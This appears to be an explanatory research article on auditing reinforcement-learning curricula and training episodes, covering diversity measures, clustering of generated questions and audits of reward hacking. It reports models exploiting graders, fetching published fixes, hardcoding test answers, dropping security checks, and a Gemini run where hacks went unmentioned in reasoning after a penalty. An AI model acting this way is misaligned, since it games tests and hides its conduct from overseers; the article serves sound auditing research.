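Inspecting the levels can reveal properties that nobody measured, but a few pictures are weak evidence of a trend. Monette and colleagues show mazes sampled halfway through training and at the end. Domain randomisation produces some unsolvable mazes, and some trivial ones at the end of training. The mazes from SFL look difficult but solvable at both points. So do the mazes from the paper's own method, NCC, which learns a probability for each level in its archive. At the end, some of NCC's mazes have shorter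 paths than SFL's. Monette and colleagues suggest that this may keep the difficulty varied and prevent overfitting, but they say that their analysis "is a hypothesis" because NCC learns which levels to choose and is hard to interpret.

The caution is justified because the pictures for NCC show only the levels with the highest probabilities, out of an archive of 4,000. NCC has a term that encourages it to spread probability over many levels, so the ones in the pictures may account for little of the training. A stronger test would weight each maze's path length by its probability and compare the average over all the mazes in the halfway archive with the average for the final one. Domain randomisation draws from a fixed distribution, so any difference between its early and late mazes is due to chance.

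Plotting a layout measure against the success rate logged at the time would reveal some of these hidden changes. In the Craftax run, such a plot would have shown the levels moving to deeper dungeon floors while the success rate stayed the same, but only if someone had thought to measure dungeon floor.

An auditor can also search for changes without naming them in advance. They could take 1,000 mazes from each half of the run, matched for block count and path length, and train a classifier to predict which half a maze came from. If it classifies about 80% of held-out mazes correctly, something besides block count and path length has changed, and the auditor can look for it. Copies of a replayed maze must not appear in both the training and test sets, because the classifier could then succeed by memorizing them. Accuracy near 50% would mean only that this classifier found no difference.

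## What does clustering reveal about generated questions and tasks?

A program can count the blocks in a maze, but a written question has no blocks. Its length and the numbers in it reveal little about what the solver has to do. To find out which kinds of question a language model trained on, an auditor can group the questions by meaning:

1. Embed each question. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often about a thousand, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
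2. Assign each question to a cluster. The usual algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings, and each question joins the nearest one.
3. Count the questions in each cluster separately for each phase of training, weighting them by exposure if the records allow it.
4. Read examples from every cluster, because the algorithm gives clusters numbers, not names.

The same steps work for tasks written in code, such as OMNI-EPIC's. An auditor could embed each task's English description, or embed its program to capture differences in the reward.

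### How evenly the questions are spread

Step 3 produces a long list of counts, which a few numbers can summarise. Let K be the number of clusters, N the number of questions, nₖ the number of questions in cluster k, and pₖ = nₖ/N. A cluster is active if it contains at least one question. Two other common measures are

normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

Gini coefficient = Σᵢ Σⱼ |nᵢ − nⱼ| / (2KN)

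Normalised entropy is 1 when all clusters hold the same number of items and 0 when one cluster holds them all. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all clusters hold the same number and close to 1 when one of many clusters holds them all. The table shows the measures for three invented batches of 20 questions in four clusters.

| Questions per cluster | Active clusters | Normalised entropy | Gini coefficient |
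|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The batch with 17 questions in one cluster has twice as many active clusters as the batch split between two, but it is more concentrated by the other measures. Measures can also disagree on real data. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained the small language model GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the first. But the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same fell by almost half, because the model also used its most common words less. A curriculum could similarly lose its rare topics while becoming more even across the common ones, and an auditor who reported only one measure would miss one of these changes.

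The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), needs no clusters. A program calculates the similarity of every pair of questions, puts the results in a table with n rows and n columns, and divides each entry by n. The eigenvalues λᵢ of that table add up to 1 and describe how the questions spread over independent directions. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi Score estimates how many distinct questions a set effectively contains. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score ranges from 1, when all n questions are identical, to n, when they are completely dissimilar. For two questions with a similarity of 0.8, the normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of 1.38. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of questions, so researchers usually compute the score on a sample of a few thousand.

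### Polynomials in cluster 44

Mishra used clusters to compare the questions generated by three proposers: an untrained model with 4 billion parameters, the same model after R-Zero training, and the same model after Prism training. The 128 clusters came from about 12,500 problems in the MATH training set. Mishra fixed them before training began, so the counts for all three proposers refer to the same clusters.

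| Proposer | Active clusters | Normalised entropy | Effective clusters | Gini coefficient | Share in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 0.71 | 31 | 0.81 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 0.53 | 13 | 0.90 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 0.83 | 56 | 0.66 | 42.4% |

The "effective clusters" column gives the number of equally full clusters that would have the published entropy. By this measure, R-Zero's questions lost more than half their variety, although the number of active clusters fell by only about a quarter. Cluster 44 held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. These figures imply a sample of roughly 2,500 questions, with almost two in five of them in that cluster.

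A larger sample tends to reach more clusters, so an auditor should compare samples of similar size. Sample size can't explain why R-Zero reached fewer clusters here, because its sample seems to have been the larger one. The spread of the untrained model's counts is only possible if its sample had about 2,100 questions or fewer.

Cluster 44 consists almost entirely of variations on one problem, which asks for the smallest n that makes a polynomial such as xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + 1 divisible by another polynomial. Reading the examples also reveals a question with no answer, which no count would show. The question, printed in the paper, asks for the smallest n such that xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1. No such n exists, because any root of x² + x + 1 satisfies x³ = 1, so its powers take only three values, none of which is −1. An unanswerable question can still earn an R-Zero proposer a high reward,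 because the solver's guesses may disagree.

Prism discourages narrow repetition by multiplying the reward for a question of suitable difficulty by 1 + 5·exp(−n/n̄), where n is the running count for the question's cluster and n̄ is the average count. The multiplier is 6 for an unused cluster, 2.8 for an average one and close to 1 for one used far more than average. Assigning the clusters during training added 2.4 minutes to a 145-minute round, so it would also be practical for a team that only wanted a better log.

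The 107 active clusters are weaker evidence of variety than they look, because Prism's reward and the table use the same clusters and embedding model, so the proposer was trained to do well on this measure. Mishra acknowledges that an independent embedding model would make a better test. The benefit to the solver is also uncertain. Adding the cluster reward to R-Zero raised its score on a test of 500 MATH problems from 79.60% to 80.46%, or about four more problems. The full Prism method scored 81.02%, but reducing the weight in its multiplier from 5 to 1 lowered the score to 78.32%, below plain R-Zero.

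The fixed clusters can also hide a kind of task that is missing from the reference set, because each question is assigned to the nearest existing cluster. If the proposer began to write questions about calculating the dose of a poison, they would be assigned to some mathematics cluster, perhaps one about ratios, and the table would show only a higher count for ratios. An auditor can check for this by measuring how far each question lies from its cluster's centre. About 1% of questions should lie further out than 99% of the MATH problems do. If 10% of them do, the auditor should read those questions and cluster the generated set again from scratch.

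### Collapse within one round

Mishra's table has one row per proposer, so it doesn't show when R-Zero's questions became narrow. Dineen and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and measured the questions after each round. Nearly all of the proposer's collapse happened between the first and second rounds.

The clearest sign was how often the solver's ten answers to a question agreed. The paper calls this measure "mean difficulty", but higher values mean easier questions. Average agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger one, and the filter's upper limit is 0.7. Three other measures also settled by the second round:

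- the Vendi score
- the entropy of the proposer's choices of its next token, which is high when it considers many continuations
- epiplexity, which measures how much structure a fresh copy of the base model can learn from the questions

Two common measures, Self-BLEU and the novelty rate, stayed flat for the whole run. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the questions share. The novelty rate is the share of questions whose embeddings lie more than a set distance from those of every question in earlier rounds. It uses the same embeddings as the Vendi score, so measuring meaning instead of wording wasn't enough to detect the collapse, and the choice of calculation also mattered.

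The flat measures were still useful for comparing runs. Dineen and colleagues also tested vocabulary dropout, which blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch so that it can't keep reusing the same phrases. With dropout, Self-BLEU was about half as high and the novelty rate was 1.5 to 2 times as high. An auditor with two runs could have used either measure to see which run was more repetitive, but not to tell when the change happened within one run.

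The researchers also pooled the questions from successive rounds and computed Vendi scores on samples of up to 2,000. For the larger model without dropout, the score was 40.0 for the first round alone and 42.2 for all five together, so the four later rounds added the equivalent of about two distinct questions. The smaller model's score rose more, from 44.6 to 52.1.

A record that started in the second round would miss the collapse and show a fairly stable curriculum. The first round is therefore the most valuable to save, along with a sample from the untrained proposer.

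Reading examples is useful here too. The prompt asks the proposer for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, but one of the larger model's questions in round five asks how many batches it takes to bake 60 cookies on five trays that hold 12 each. The researchers picked their examples in pairs with matching themes, so this question may not be typical of the run. Still, it is very different from the polynomials that filled Mishra's R-Zero run, so auditors shouldn't assume that two runs of the same method narrow to the same kind of question.

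The proposers' own answers also became less reliable in the second round. GPT-4.1-mini solved each question independently, and its answers matched the larger proposer's on 81% of questions in round one and 46% in round two. For the smaller proposer, the rate fell from 76% to 38%. Diversity measures would not detect this, and errors can even raise diversity, because badly written questions may vary widely.

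To check whether dropout's added variety came only from ill-posed questions, the researchers recalculated the Vendi score on the questions that GPT-4.1-mini judged to be well posed. Dropout still scored higher, by 11.4 for the smaller model and 7.5 for the larger. The smaller model's result is more convincing because its two sets were similar in size, with 850 baseline questions and 925 dropout questions. For the larger model, dropout had 1,112 well-posed questions and the baseline only 465, and a larger set can score higher just because it has room for more distinct questions.

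These sets contain only questions that passed the difficulty filter. For the larger model without dropout, only 510 of the questions written in the final round (6.4%) passed, so clustering everything the proposer wrote would reveal little about the solver's training.

### Different wording, same skill

*R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways in which a repetitive curriculum can look varied. In the first, which the paper calls local diversity illusion, the questions within each batch differ from one another, but the proposer cycles through the same kinds of question from round to round. R-Zero's penalty for near-duplicates can't prevent this because it compares questions only within a batch. An auditor who clustered each round separately would also miss it, so it is better to cluster all rounds together.

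Generated text can become more varied locally while becoming less varied overall. Over the nine generations of Srivastava's GPT-2 runs, the ratio of different words to total words within 100-word stretches rose from 0.75 to 0.84, while the number of different words in the full samples fell by 43%.

Surface diversity illusion, the other form, occurs when questions look different but require nearly the same reasoning. A question about filling a tank and one about painting a fence can both require adding two rates, but an embedding model may put them in separate clusters because one is about water and the other about paint. *R-Diverse* therefore measures diversity by the skills a question exercises. It also keeps a memory of earlier questions. Its solvers kept improving for more rounds than those of previous methods.

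Games make it possible to test directly whether two tasks are different. In *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes two-player games on which another model trains. The collection has 29 families of games, including three written by people. When similarity depends on the games' mechanics, the collection has a Vendi score of 9.1 out of a possible 29, and the three human-written games alone score 2.5 out of a possible 3. When similarity depends on behaviour, such as how long a game lasts and how much moving first helps a player, the scores are 5.1 and 2.2. The new games add variety, but less than their number suggests, because the full collection overlaps much more than the three human-written games do.

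The collection also contains 336 variants of these games, which show why comparing text can mislead. In 173 of them, only the way the game is written down changes, for example by using different marks on a board, so an embedding model might separate versions of the same game. The other 163 change the rules or the size. A new rule may add only a few words to the description, but in matched plays from the same random seeds, rule changes altered between 2% and 100% of the outcomes, with a median of 63%. The researchers used similar replays to find duplicates, rejecting a new game if it played much like an existing one and had the same outcome on every seed. An auditor who has the task code can do the same, but a mathematics question can't be replayed.

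An auditor can also group tasks by their effect on the model. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning*, point out that texts can be similar without changing a model's weights in similar directions, and vice versa. They estimate each example's effect on the weights from the model's final layer and its confidence in each correct token, then cluster those estimates. This takes one pass through the model per example. An audit would need a checkpoint from the relevant point in training. The method was also designed to speed up training on fixed examples, with one cluster per processor by default, so its clusters may be too broad to mean much to a reader.

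### How stable are the clusters?

A different embedding model or number of clusters would give different counts, so an auditor should repeat the analysis with several of each. Mishra's comparison uses one embedding model and one set of 128 clusters. Dineen and colleagues also measured the average distance between questions with a second embedding model, and dropout still did better than the baseline.

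*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), an economics study, sorted units into between two and ten groups to see which grouping best separated different patterns of employment. Groupings based on text beat the benchmarks for every number of groups, but the ranking of the text methods changed with the number. By analogy, a large difference, such as the one between R-Zero and Prism, is more likely than a small one between two similar runs to persist when the number of clusters changes. Repeating the clustering with 32 and with 512 clusters is an easy way to check this.

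Vendi scores from different papers aren't comparable. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models for 1,000 queries each without giving them examples. DeepSeek-V4's queries scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5's 11.1. Dineen and colleagues' collapsed proposer scored above 40, although it wrote only mathematics questions. The sample sizes differed, and the embedding models may have too, so the gap is not good evidence that its questions were more than three times as varied. Comparisons within one study are more meaningful. When Yu and colleagues drew on a pool of 175 example instructions for the prompts, the score rose to 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the pool itself.

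An auditor can also check the clusters against people's judgements. *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction* (2025) clustered social-media posts by the story they told, then asked people whether pairs of posts from the same cluster shared a story. Agreement fell from 94.5% at the strictest setting to 84% at the loosest with one embedding model, and from 92% to 80% with another. Each figure rests on 50 pairs, so the differences between the two models could be due to chance. Both posts in each pair came from the same cluster, so the check could detect different stories grouped together but not one story split across clusters. It therefore favours strict settings, which produce many small clusters. An audit should also include pairs from different clusters.

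People don't always agree about the right groups. Researchers measure agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on whether two groupings both put each pair of items together or both keep it apart. A value of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. In *HUME* (2025), people who sorted Reddit posts by topic reached an index of only 0.34, because the topics overlapped. A program whose clusters matched one person's with an index of 0.34 would be doing about as well as a second person. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) compares a program's clusters with those of two participants, and the two participants' clusters with each other.

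Clustering works worst for rare tasks. If Mishra's cluster of 951 contained 10 hazardous questions, an auditor who read 20 random questions from it would have an 81% chance of seeing none of them. The summary numbers wouldn't help either. If 10 copies of a completely new question replaced 10 of 2,500 others, a Vendi score of 40 would rise only to about 40.5. Splitting large clusters further and reading the questions furthest from their centres would improve the odds. If the hazard is known in advance, it is better to search for it directly, with keywords or a classifier. The earlier estimates of unseen kinds are more useful for hazards the auditor can't specify in advance.

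### Overlap with the test tasks

Similarity measures can also show whether generated training tasks resemble the tasks used to test the agent. If they do, a good test score may partly reflect familiarity. Xie and Chen (2026), in *ASIL*, carried out an unusually detailed audit of this kind. They trained language models to operate 15 applications, such as spreadsheets and image editors, through structured commands instead of mouse clicks. Before reinforcement learning began, a language model generated training tasks by rewriting templates, changing details such as the workplace, file names and labels. The audit compared each candidate with a set of reference tasks and gave it a risk score:

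risk = 0.36 · shared words + 0.18 · shared character sequences + 0.28 · shared structure + 0.18 · shared meaning

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The audit accepted candidates that scored below 0.55, flagged those from 0.55 up to 0.72, and rejected those at 0.72 or above. It also rejected clear duplicates, such as tasks with the same source.

With this formula alone, the audit accepted 978 of 1,024 candidates, flagged 46 and rejected none. Xie and Chen then had GPT-5.4 inspect the riskiest pairs and label them, for example as near-duplicates or as tasks from the same template. With GPT-5.4 added as a judge, an audit of 1,024 candidates accepted 60, flagged 515 and rejected 449.

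The weights help explain the gap, because words and character sequences make up 0.54 of the score, and those are what the generator changes when it rewrites a template. A candidate with the same structure and meaning as a test task but no words in common would score 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46, so the formula would accept it. The stricter result depends on how well GPT-5.4 distinguishes a rewritten template from a new task.

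The final pool of 512 training tasks contained no rejected candidates, but only 91 had been accepted outright. The other 421 came from the flagged range, and Xie and Chen say they don't consider the pool free of templates. They used 320 of its tasks for reinforcement learning, during which the larger model's test score rose from 80.4 to 82.2. The audit doesn't show how much of that gain came from familiar templates. They could find out by comparing the gain on test tasks that closely resemble a training task with the gain on the rest.

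## What do audits of training episodes find that task lists miss?

Clustering can show that a model practised building database servers, but not what it did to earn its rewards. One training task for Avalon-M1-Mini, a language model with 120 billion parameters, was to build a Redis server (a kind of database) from scratch in Rust. A task list would count each episode of this task as practice in Rust, but *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that one submission was a Rust program that launched a server written in Python. The sandbox that should have prevented this had never switched on.

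Researchers call this reward hacking: earning reward through a fault in the environment or the grader instead of by doing the task. The reward code may accept a wrong answer, the environment may contain the solution, or the scoring may reward a shortcut. To find out which behaviour training reinforced, an auditor needs the episodes and the rewards actually used in training, as well as the tasks.

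### 305 fixes in one training run

Avalon was trained on 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own tools and grader. The developers used prioritised level replay to choose among the tasks. They had checked the environments beforehand, but they found many of the faults only when the model began to exploit them.

Every one to three days, they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. For each session they extracted the text and reward of every tool result, every error, and the reason the session ended. They then looked for four things:

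- events that should be impossible, such as a session with two final results
- sessions lost to crashes
- suspicious actions, such as opening the grader's files or downloading from a site that hosts code
- large groups of sessions with exactly the same score

They also took the three best sessions in each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits, and checked what it did. They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the run, they merged 305 fixes into 114 repositories of environment code. A repository can appear in several rows of the table.

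| Fault | Repositories with a fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback, metadata or error messages revealed the answer or the hidden tests | 60 |
| Crashes or resource limits ended sessions | 49 |
| The grader marked repeat submissions again | 48 |
| The grader gave wrong marks, or the task was broken | 34 |
| An input that earned no grade ended the episode | 24 |
| Agents working in parallel interfered with one another | 24 |
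| Checks blocked honest work, or results stayed hidden | 23 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The submission handed the work to a forbidden program | 15 |
| The agent could recover the solution from files, version history or the network | 14 |
| The reward paid for the wrong thing, such as more tool calls | 11 |
| A language model used as a grader timed out or gave no verdict | 11 |
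| The list of tasks was unstable or contained empty prompts | 3 |
| The submission contained a table of expected outputs | 2 |

Some of these faults were visible from the scores alone. In one environment, the agent must write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every test case scored 28.74, three quarters of the best honest score. Of the 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly this score. The developers mostly responded to such faults by changing the scoring so that constant answers earn about zero.

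Other faults showed up only in the agents' actions. In OpenSWE, a set of tasks about repairing real software, the repository's version history originally included the published fix. After the developers removed it, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, so they earned about 87% of all the reward in that sample, even though the task descriptions still asked for a repair.

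The table counts repositories, so it doesn't show how much training a leak affected. A leak in one repository could have affected a handful of sessions or nearly all of them, and fixing it doesn't undo earlier weight updates. To measure the past effect, an auditor could search the earlier episodes for the same suspicious action and add up how much training used those episodes.

Many of the faults also penalised honest work. If a grader crashes and returns zero, the model trains on that zero as if the work had failed. Zarov and colleagues note that such zeros tend to occur more often with particular behaviours, so they bias training instead of just adding noise. For example, if large programs run out of memory more often than small ones, false zeros would teach the model to write small programs.

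### What a confirmed rate below 2% covers

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi screened its environments more heavily before training. An agent attempted each coding task four times. A second agent compared the attempts with the task description, the tests and the reference solution, and flagged wrong solutions that had passed and correct ones that had failed. Another model, the "hack agent", then searched the environments for leaks and other weaknesses. The developers fixed the weaknesses it found and ran it again, repeating the process until it found no successful exploit in any environment.

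Xiaomi also audited trajectories offline throughout training, because the model might learn shortcuts that the hack agent had missed. For many coding tasks, a grader model compared the attempts during training. If it confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the run.

This criterion is narrow. It leaves out attempts where the model worked out a wrong solution by itself and the tests were too weak to reject it, because those attempts don't depend on a leaked answer. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be 500 per step if the share refers to all of them.

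An auditor also needs the final reward the program computed, because the correction can change which attempts training reinforces. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts at a task pass the tests, and the grader confirms that two of the eight copied a published fix. Based on the tests alone, the average reward is 0.5 and every passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5. After the correction, the average is 6/16 = 0.375, so the two copies have an advantage of −0.375 and the other six passing attempts have +0.625. Training therefore makes copying less likely, but an auditor who had only the test results would conclude the opposite. Xiaomi's method then adjusts the advantages again for the quality of each solution, so the test results wouldn't give the right weights for the other six either.

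Developers treat confirmed hacks in different ways. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another coding model, describes leaving them out of training. It also describes sorting failures by cause, so that the model learns from its own mistakes but failures caused by a broken environment don't affect its weights. So two failed sessions can look the same in a task list even though only one of them changed the model.

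Even heavily screened tasks can leak their solutions. Zarov and colleagues found that 519 of the 2,698 tasks in the MiMo coding environment, about a fifth, still had the finished code on another branch of the repository. They may have used a different version of the tasks from Xiaomi's, so this doesn't show that the leak reached Xiaomi's own run. The finding is still a good reason to repeat the screening whenever someone repackages a set of tasks.

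### Running the answers

A reviewer who reads a solution can misjudge it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran the solutions instead and compared them with known correct ones. The paper measures both how many tasks would reward a wrong answer and how many rewarded answers were wrong.

For the first measurement, Rajan used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. A language model acting as an attacker was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. If a patch passed, a program compared the patch's text with the correct fix and then ran both on 6 to 12 inputs.

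With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate on the same tasks and tests averaged 57.8% over three runs. The rate was 32.0% when that model couldn't see any of the correct fix. A hackability rate therefore means little without knowing which model was the attacker and what it could see.

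The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4. It counted 14 tasks as hackable, but on three of them the attacker had solved the task instead of cheating as it was supposed to. The only patches that passed on those three were the correct fix, apart from trivial differences in wording.

Rajan's second measurement drew on the 5,016 episodes used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Each episode had been kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches whose text differed from the correct fix, each from a different task. The share of faulty patches depends heavily on what counts as a fault.

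| Criterion | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the correct fix on at least one input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input that the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| A language-model reviewer also judges the fix to be wrong | 60 | 6.9% |

The first criterion is too broad, because two good solutions can differ in ways that nobody specified. Even among the 169 patches that meet the second criterion, the reviewer considered 91 harmless (some only put results in a different order), 18 unclear and 60 wrong. One of the wrong fixes detected the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers, and another dropped security checks from code that issues access tokens. A task list would show both as successful repairs.

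Rajan found lower rates in two other training sets, R2E-Gym (5.4%) and Open-SWE-Traces (2.3%). The three rates can't be ranked fairly because the procedure for Open-SWE-Traces was stricter and left some suspicious cases unreviewed.

### How often are automated reviewers wrong?

The 6.9% figure depends on a language model's judgement. A second model, which wasn't given the first one's verdicts, marked 56 of the same 60 patches as wrong, along with 32 others. Counting only the patches that both models marked as wrong gives 6.4%, and counting those that either marked as wrong gives 10.5%. No person labelled any of these patches, and comparing the models can't reveal mistakes they share.

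Rajan tested another automated judge more directly, by running the tests it approved. A language model wrote extra tests to catch the wrong patches from the SWE-bench attacks, and a judge model predicted whether each test would work. A working test has to pass the correct fix and fail the wrong patch. The judge approved 92 tests, and running them settled 61 cases. The judge was right about 31 of these and wrong about 30. Of the 30 bad tests, 14 rejected the correct fix and 16 accepted both patches. In the run that allowed the cleanest comparison of claims with results, the judge marked 7 of 8 faulty tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

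The judge did better, getting 26 of 42 verdicts right, in runs where a program first discarded tests that failed the correct fix. These error rates come from one family of models predicting how code would behave. A reviewer looking for downloads from GitHub has an easier job, since the command is in the log.

To see what such errors do to an audit, let t be the true share of episodes with hacks, s the share of hacks that the reviewer catches, and f the share of honest episodes that it flags by mistake. Then

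share flagged = t · s + (1 − t) · f

Suppose that 2% of episodes contain hacks, and that a reviewer catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest episodes. The reviewer then flags 6.7% of all episodes, made up of 1.8% that contain hacks and 4.9% that are honest, so nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms. If someone then checks every flag perfectly, the false alarms disappear and the confirmed rate is the true rate times the share of hacks the reviewer catches, or 2% × 90% = 1.8%.

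A confirmed rate is therefore a lower bound on the true rate, provided that the confirmation step makes no mistakes. The size of the gap depends on s, the share of hacks the reviewer catches. A confirmed rate of 2% means a true rate of 4% if the reviewer catches half of the hacks, and 10% if it catches a fifth.

An auditor can estimate how many hacks the reviewer missed by carefully checking a random sample of the episodes that the reviewer passed. Suppose 400 of 25,000 episodes are confirmed hacks, which is 1.6%. The auditor checks 500 of the other 24,600 and finds 10 more hacks, or 2%. That suggests the reviewer missed about 490 hacks and the true rate is 3.6%, with a 95% range of roughly 2.5% to 5%. Planting known hacks among the episodes takes less work, but it measures only how well the reviewer catches the kinds that someone thought to plant.

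### A penalty on the wrong text

The share of hacks that a reviewer catches can also change during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This error would not have changed the task list. To find it in the records, an auditor would need to know which text the reward calculation used.

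Google later analysed the penalty's effect on the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

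Someone who tracked only how often the reasoning admitted to a hack would have thought the problem was shrinking. A reviewer who noticed every admission could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, this reviewer would have found about 10% fewer at the end (1.26 × 63.6 = 80, compared with 88.8), even though there were more of them.

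The same problem could affect any run that uses a reviewer's findings to set rewards. If hacks earn nothing when the reviewer catches them but still earn rewards when it doesn't, training favours the kinds it misses, and the true rate of hacking could grow while the confirmed rate stays steady. Google's policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. An advantage of Xiaomi's approach is that the model doesn't learn from rewards the developers know are undeserved. A sensible compromise would be to keep a second reviewer that never influences the rewards and that examines actions and submitted work, which are harder to disguise than reasoning.

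### Tasks that appear during training

People wrote or collected many of the tasks in these audits. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs that people reported and fixed. Xiaomi used requests from its own employees, published code changes and tasks from data vendors, though language models wrote many of the descriptions and tests. The tasks behind SWE-agent-LM-32B are closer to generated ones, because they are artificial bugs inserted into real software and described by a language model. But in general, developers prepared the tasks before reinforcement learning began, so the fault rates above can't be used as estimates for a run whose tasks are written in response to the student.

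The effect of selection carries over, and it could make faults more important. Suppose one task had the same success rates as the OpenSWE sample, with every attempt either passing or failing. Honest attempts would succeed 5% of the time, giving a learnability of about 0.05. With 24 of 66 attempts fetching the fix, overall success would be 24% and learnability 0.18. A curriculum that favours learnability would give the leaky task nearly four times the value it would have without the leak. If the student later learned to copy the fix every time, learnability would fall to zero, and the task could drop out of the archive along with the evidence of the leak.

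A proposer that earns reward for tasks of medium difficulty has a similar incentive. It could learn to write tasks with a loophole that the solver finds about half the time. None of these audits tested for this, but an auditor could do so by comparing fault rates in tasks the proposer wrote early and late in the run.

Methods differ in how much reward code an auditor must check. R-Zero applies one rule to every question, so an auditor can study the rule once. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes new reward code for each task, so each program could contain its own fault.

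Generated tasks often lack the correct solution that Rajan's comparisons require. A larger log doesn't solve this problem, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose a grader accepts two answers to a question, and either both are right or only the first is. The grader gives the same rewards in either case, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record. An auditor therefore can't use the record to tell the two cases apart, even if it includes every answer, probability and weight update. The proof assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer and that the record contains no information about correctness besides the rewards.

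Rising rewards don't necessarily mean that the agent is improving either. If the share of answers accepted rises from 50% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 42%.

An auditor overcomes this limit by using outside knowledge, for example by redoing a calculation or running a program on new inputs. The auditor still needs the episodes, because they contain the answers to check. Moya and colleagues also used correctness labels for some of the answers to adjust training. In their test on a language model, correctness had been falling while reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the decline in correctness.

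Some checks need no correct solution. Zarov and colleagues recommend giving each grader an empty answer, a constant answer and a program that always fails, and checking that each scores about zero. A training program could do this automatically for every new task before giving it to the student. That would catch a grader like the one for WebAssembly, but not one that accepts a plausible wrong answer.

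## Does a known training distribution predict how the agent behaves?

Even if an auditor reconstructs every level, every reward and the exact amount of training on each, they can only partly predict from this record what the agent will do in a maze it has never seen.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in nearly all of the training mazes. A mouse that learns to go to the cheese then earns almost the same reward as one that learns to go to the corner. If the cheese is somewhere else, the second mouse runs skilfully to an empty corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The corner is a proxy goal, because pursuing it usually earned the reward in training.

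*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sorts levels by whether the true goal (reaching the cheese) and the proxy goal (reaching the corner) call for different behaviour. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than a set amount C of the true return. The student can learn to prefer the cheese to the corner only from distinguishing levels.

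### Two theorems about rare levels

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use, with returns between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose that it finds one whose average return is within ε of the best. The first theorem covers training on a fixed distribution, as in domain randomisation. If α ≤ ε, at least one of the policies that training could find pursues the proxy goal everywhere, and in use its return satisfies

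V(policy, use) < V(best policy, use) − βC

The proof uses a policy that always heads for the corner. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is 1%, it loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but it loses more than 0.9 in deployment if every maze there is distinguishing and C is 0.9.

The second theorem covers training that minimises the worst-case regret, the aim of many UED methods. Any policy within ε of the minimum satisfies

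V(policy, use) ≥ V(best policy, use) − ε

This holds for any mixture of levels from the space the teacher can search. A student that ignored the cheese would have high regret on distinguishing levels, so a teacher that selects for the highest regret would keep choosing those levels until the student changed.

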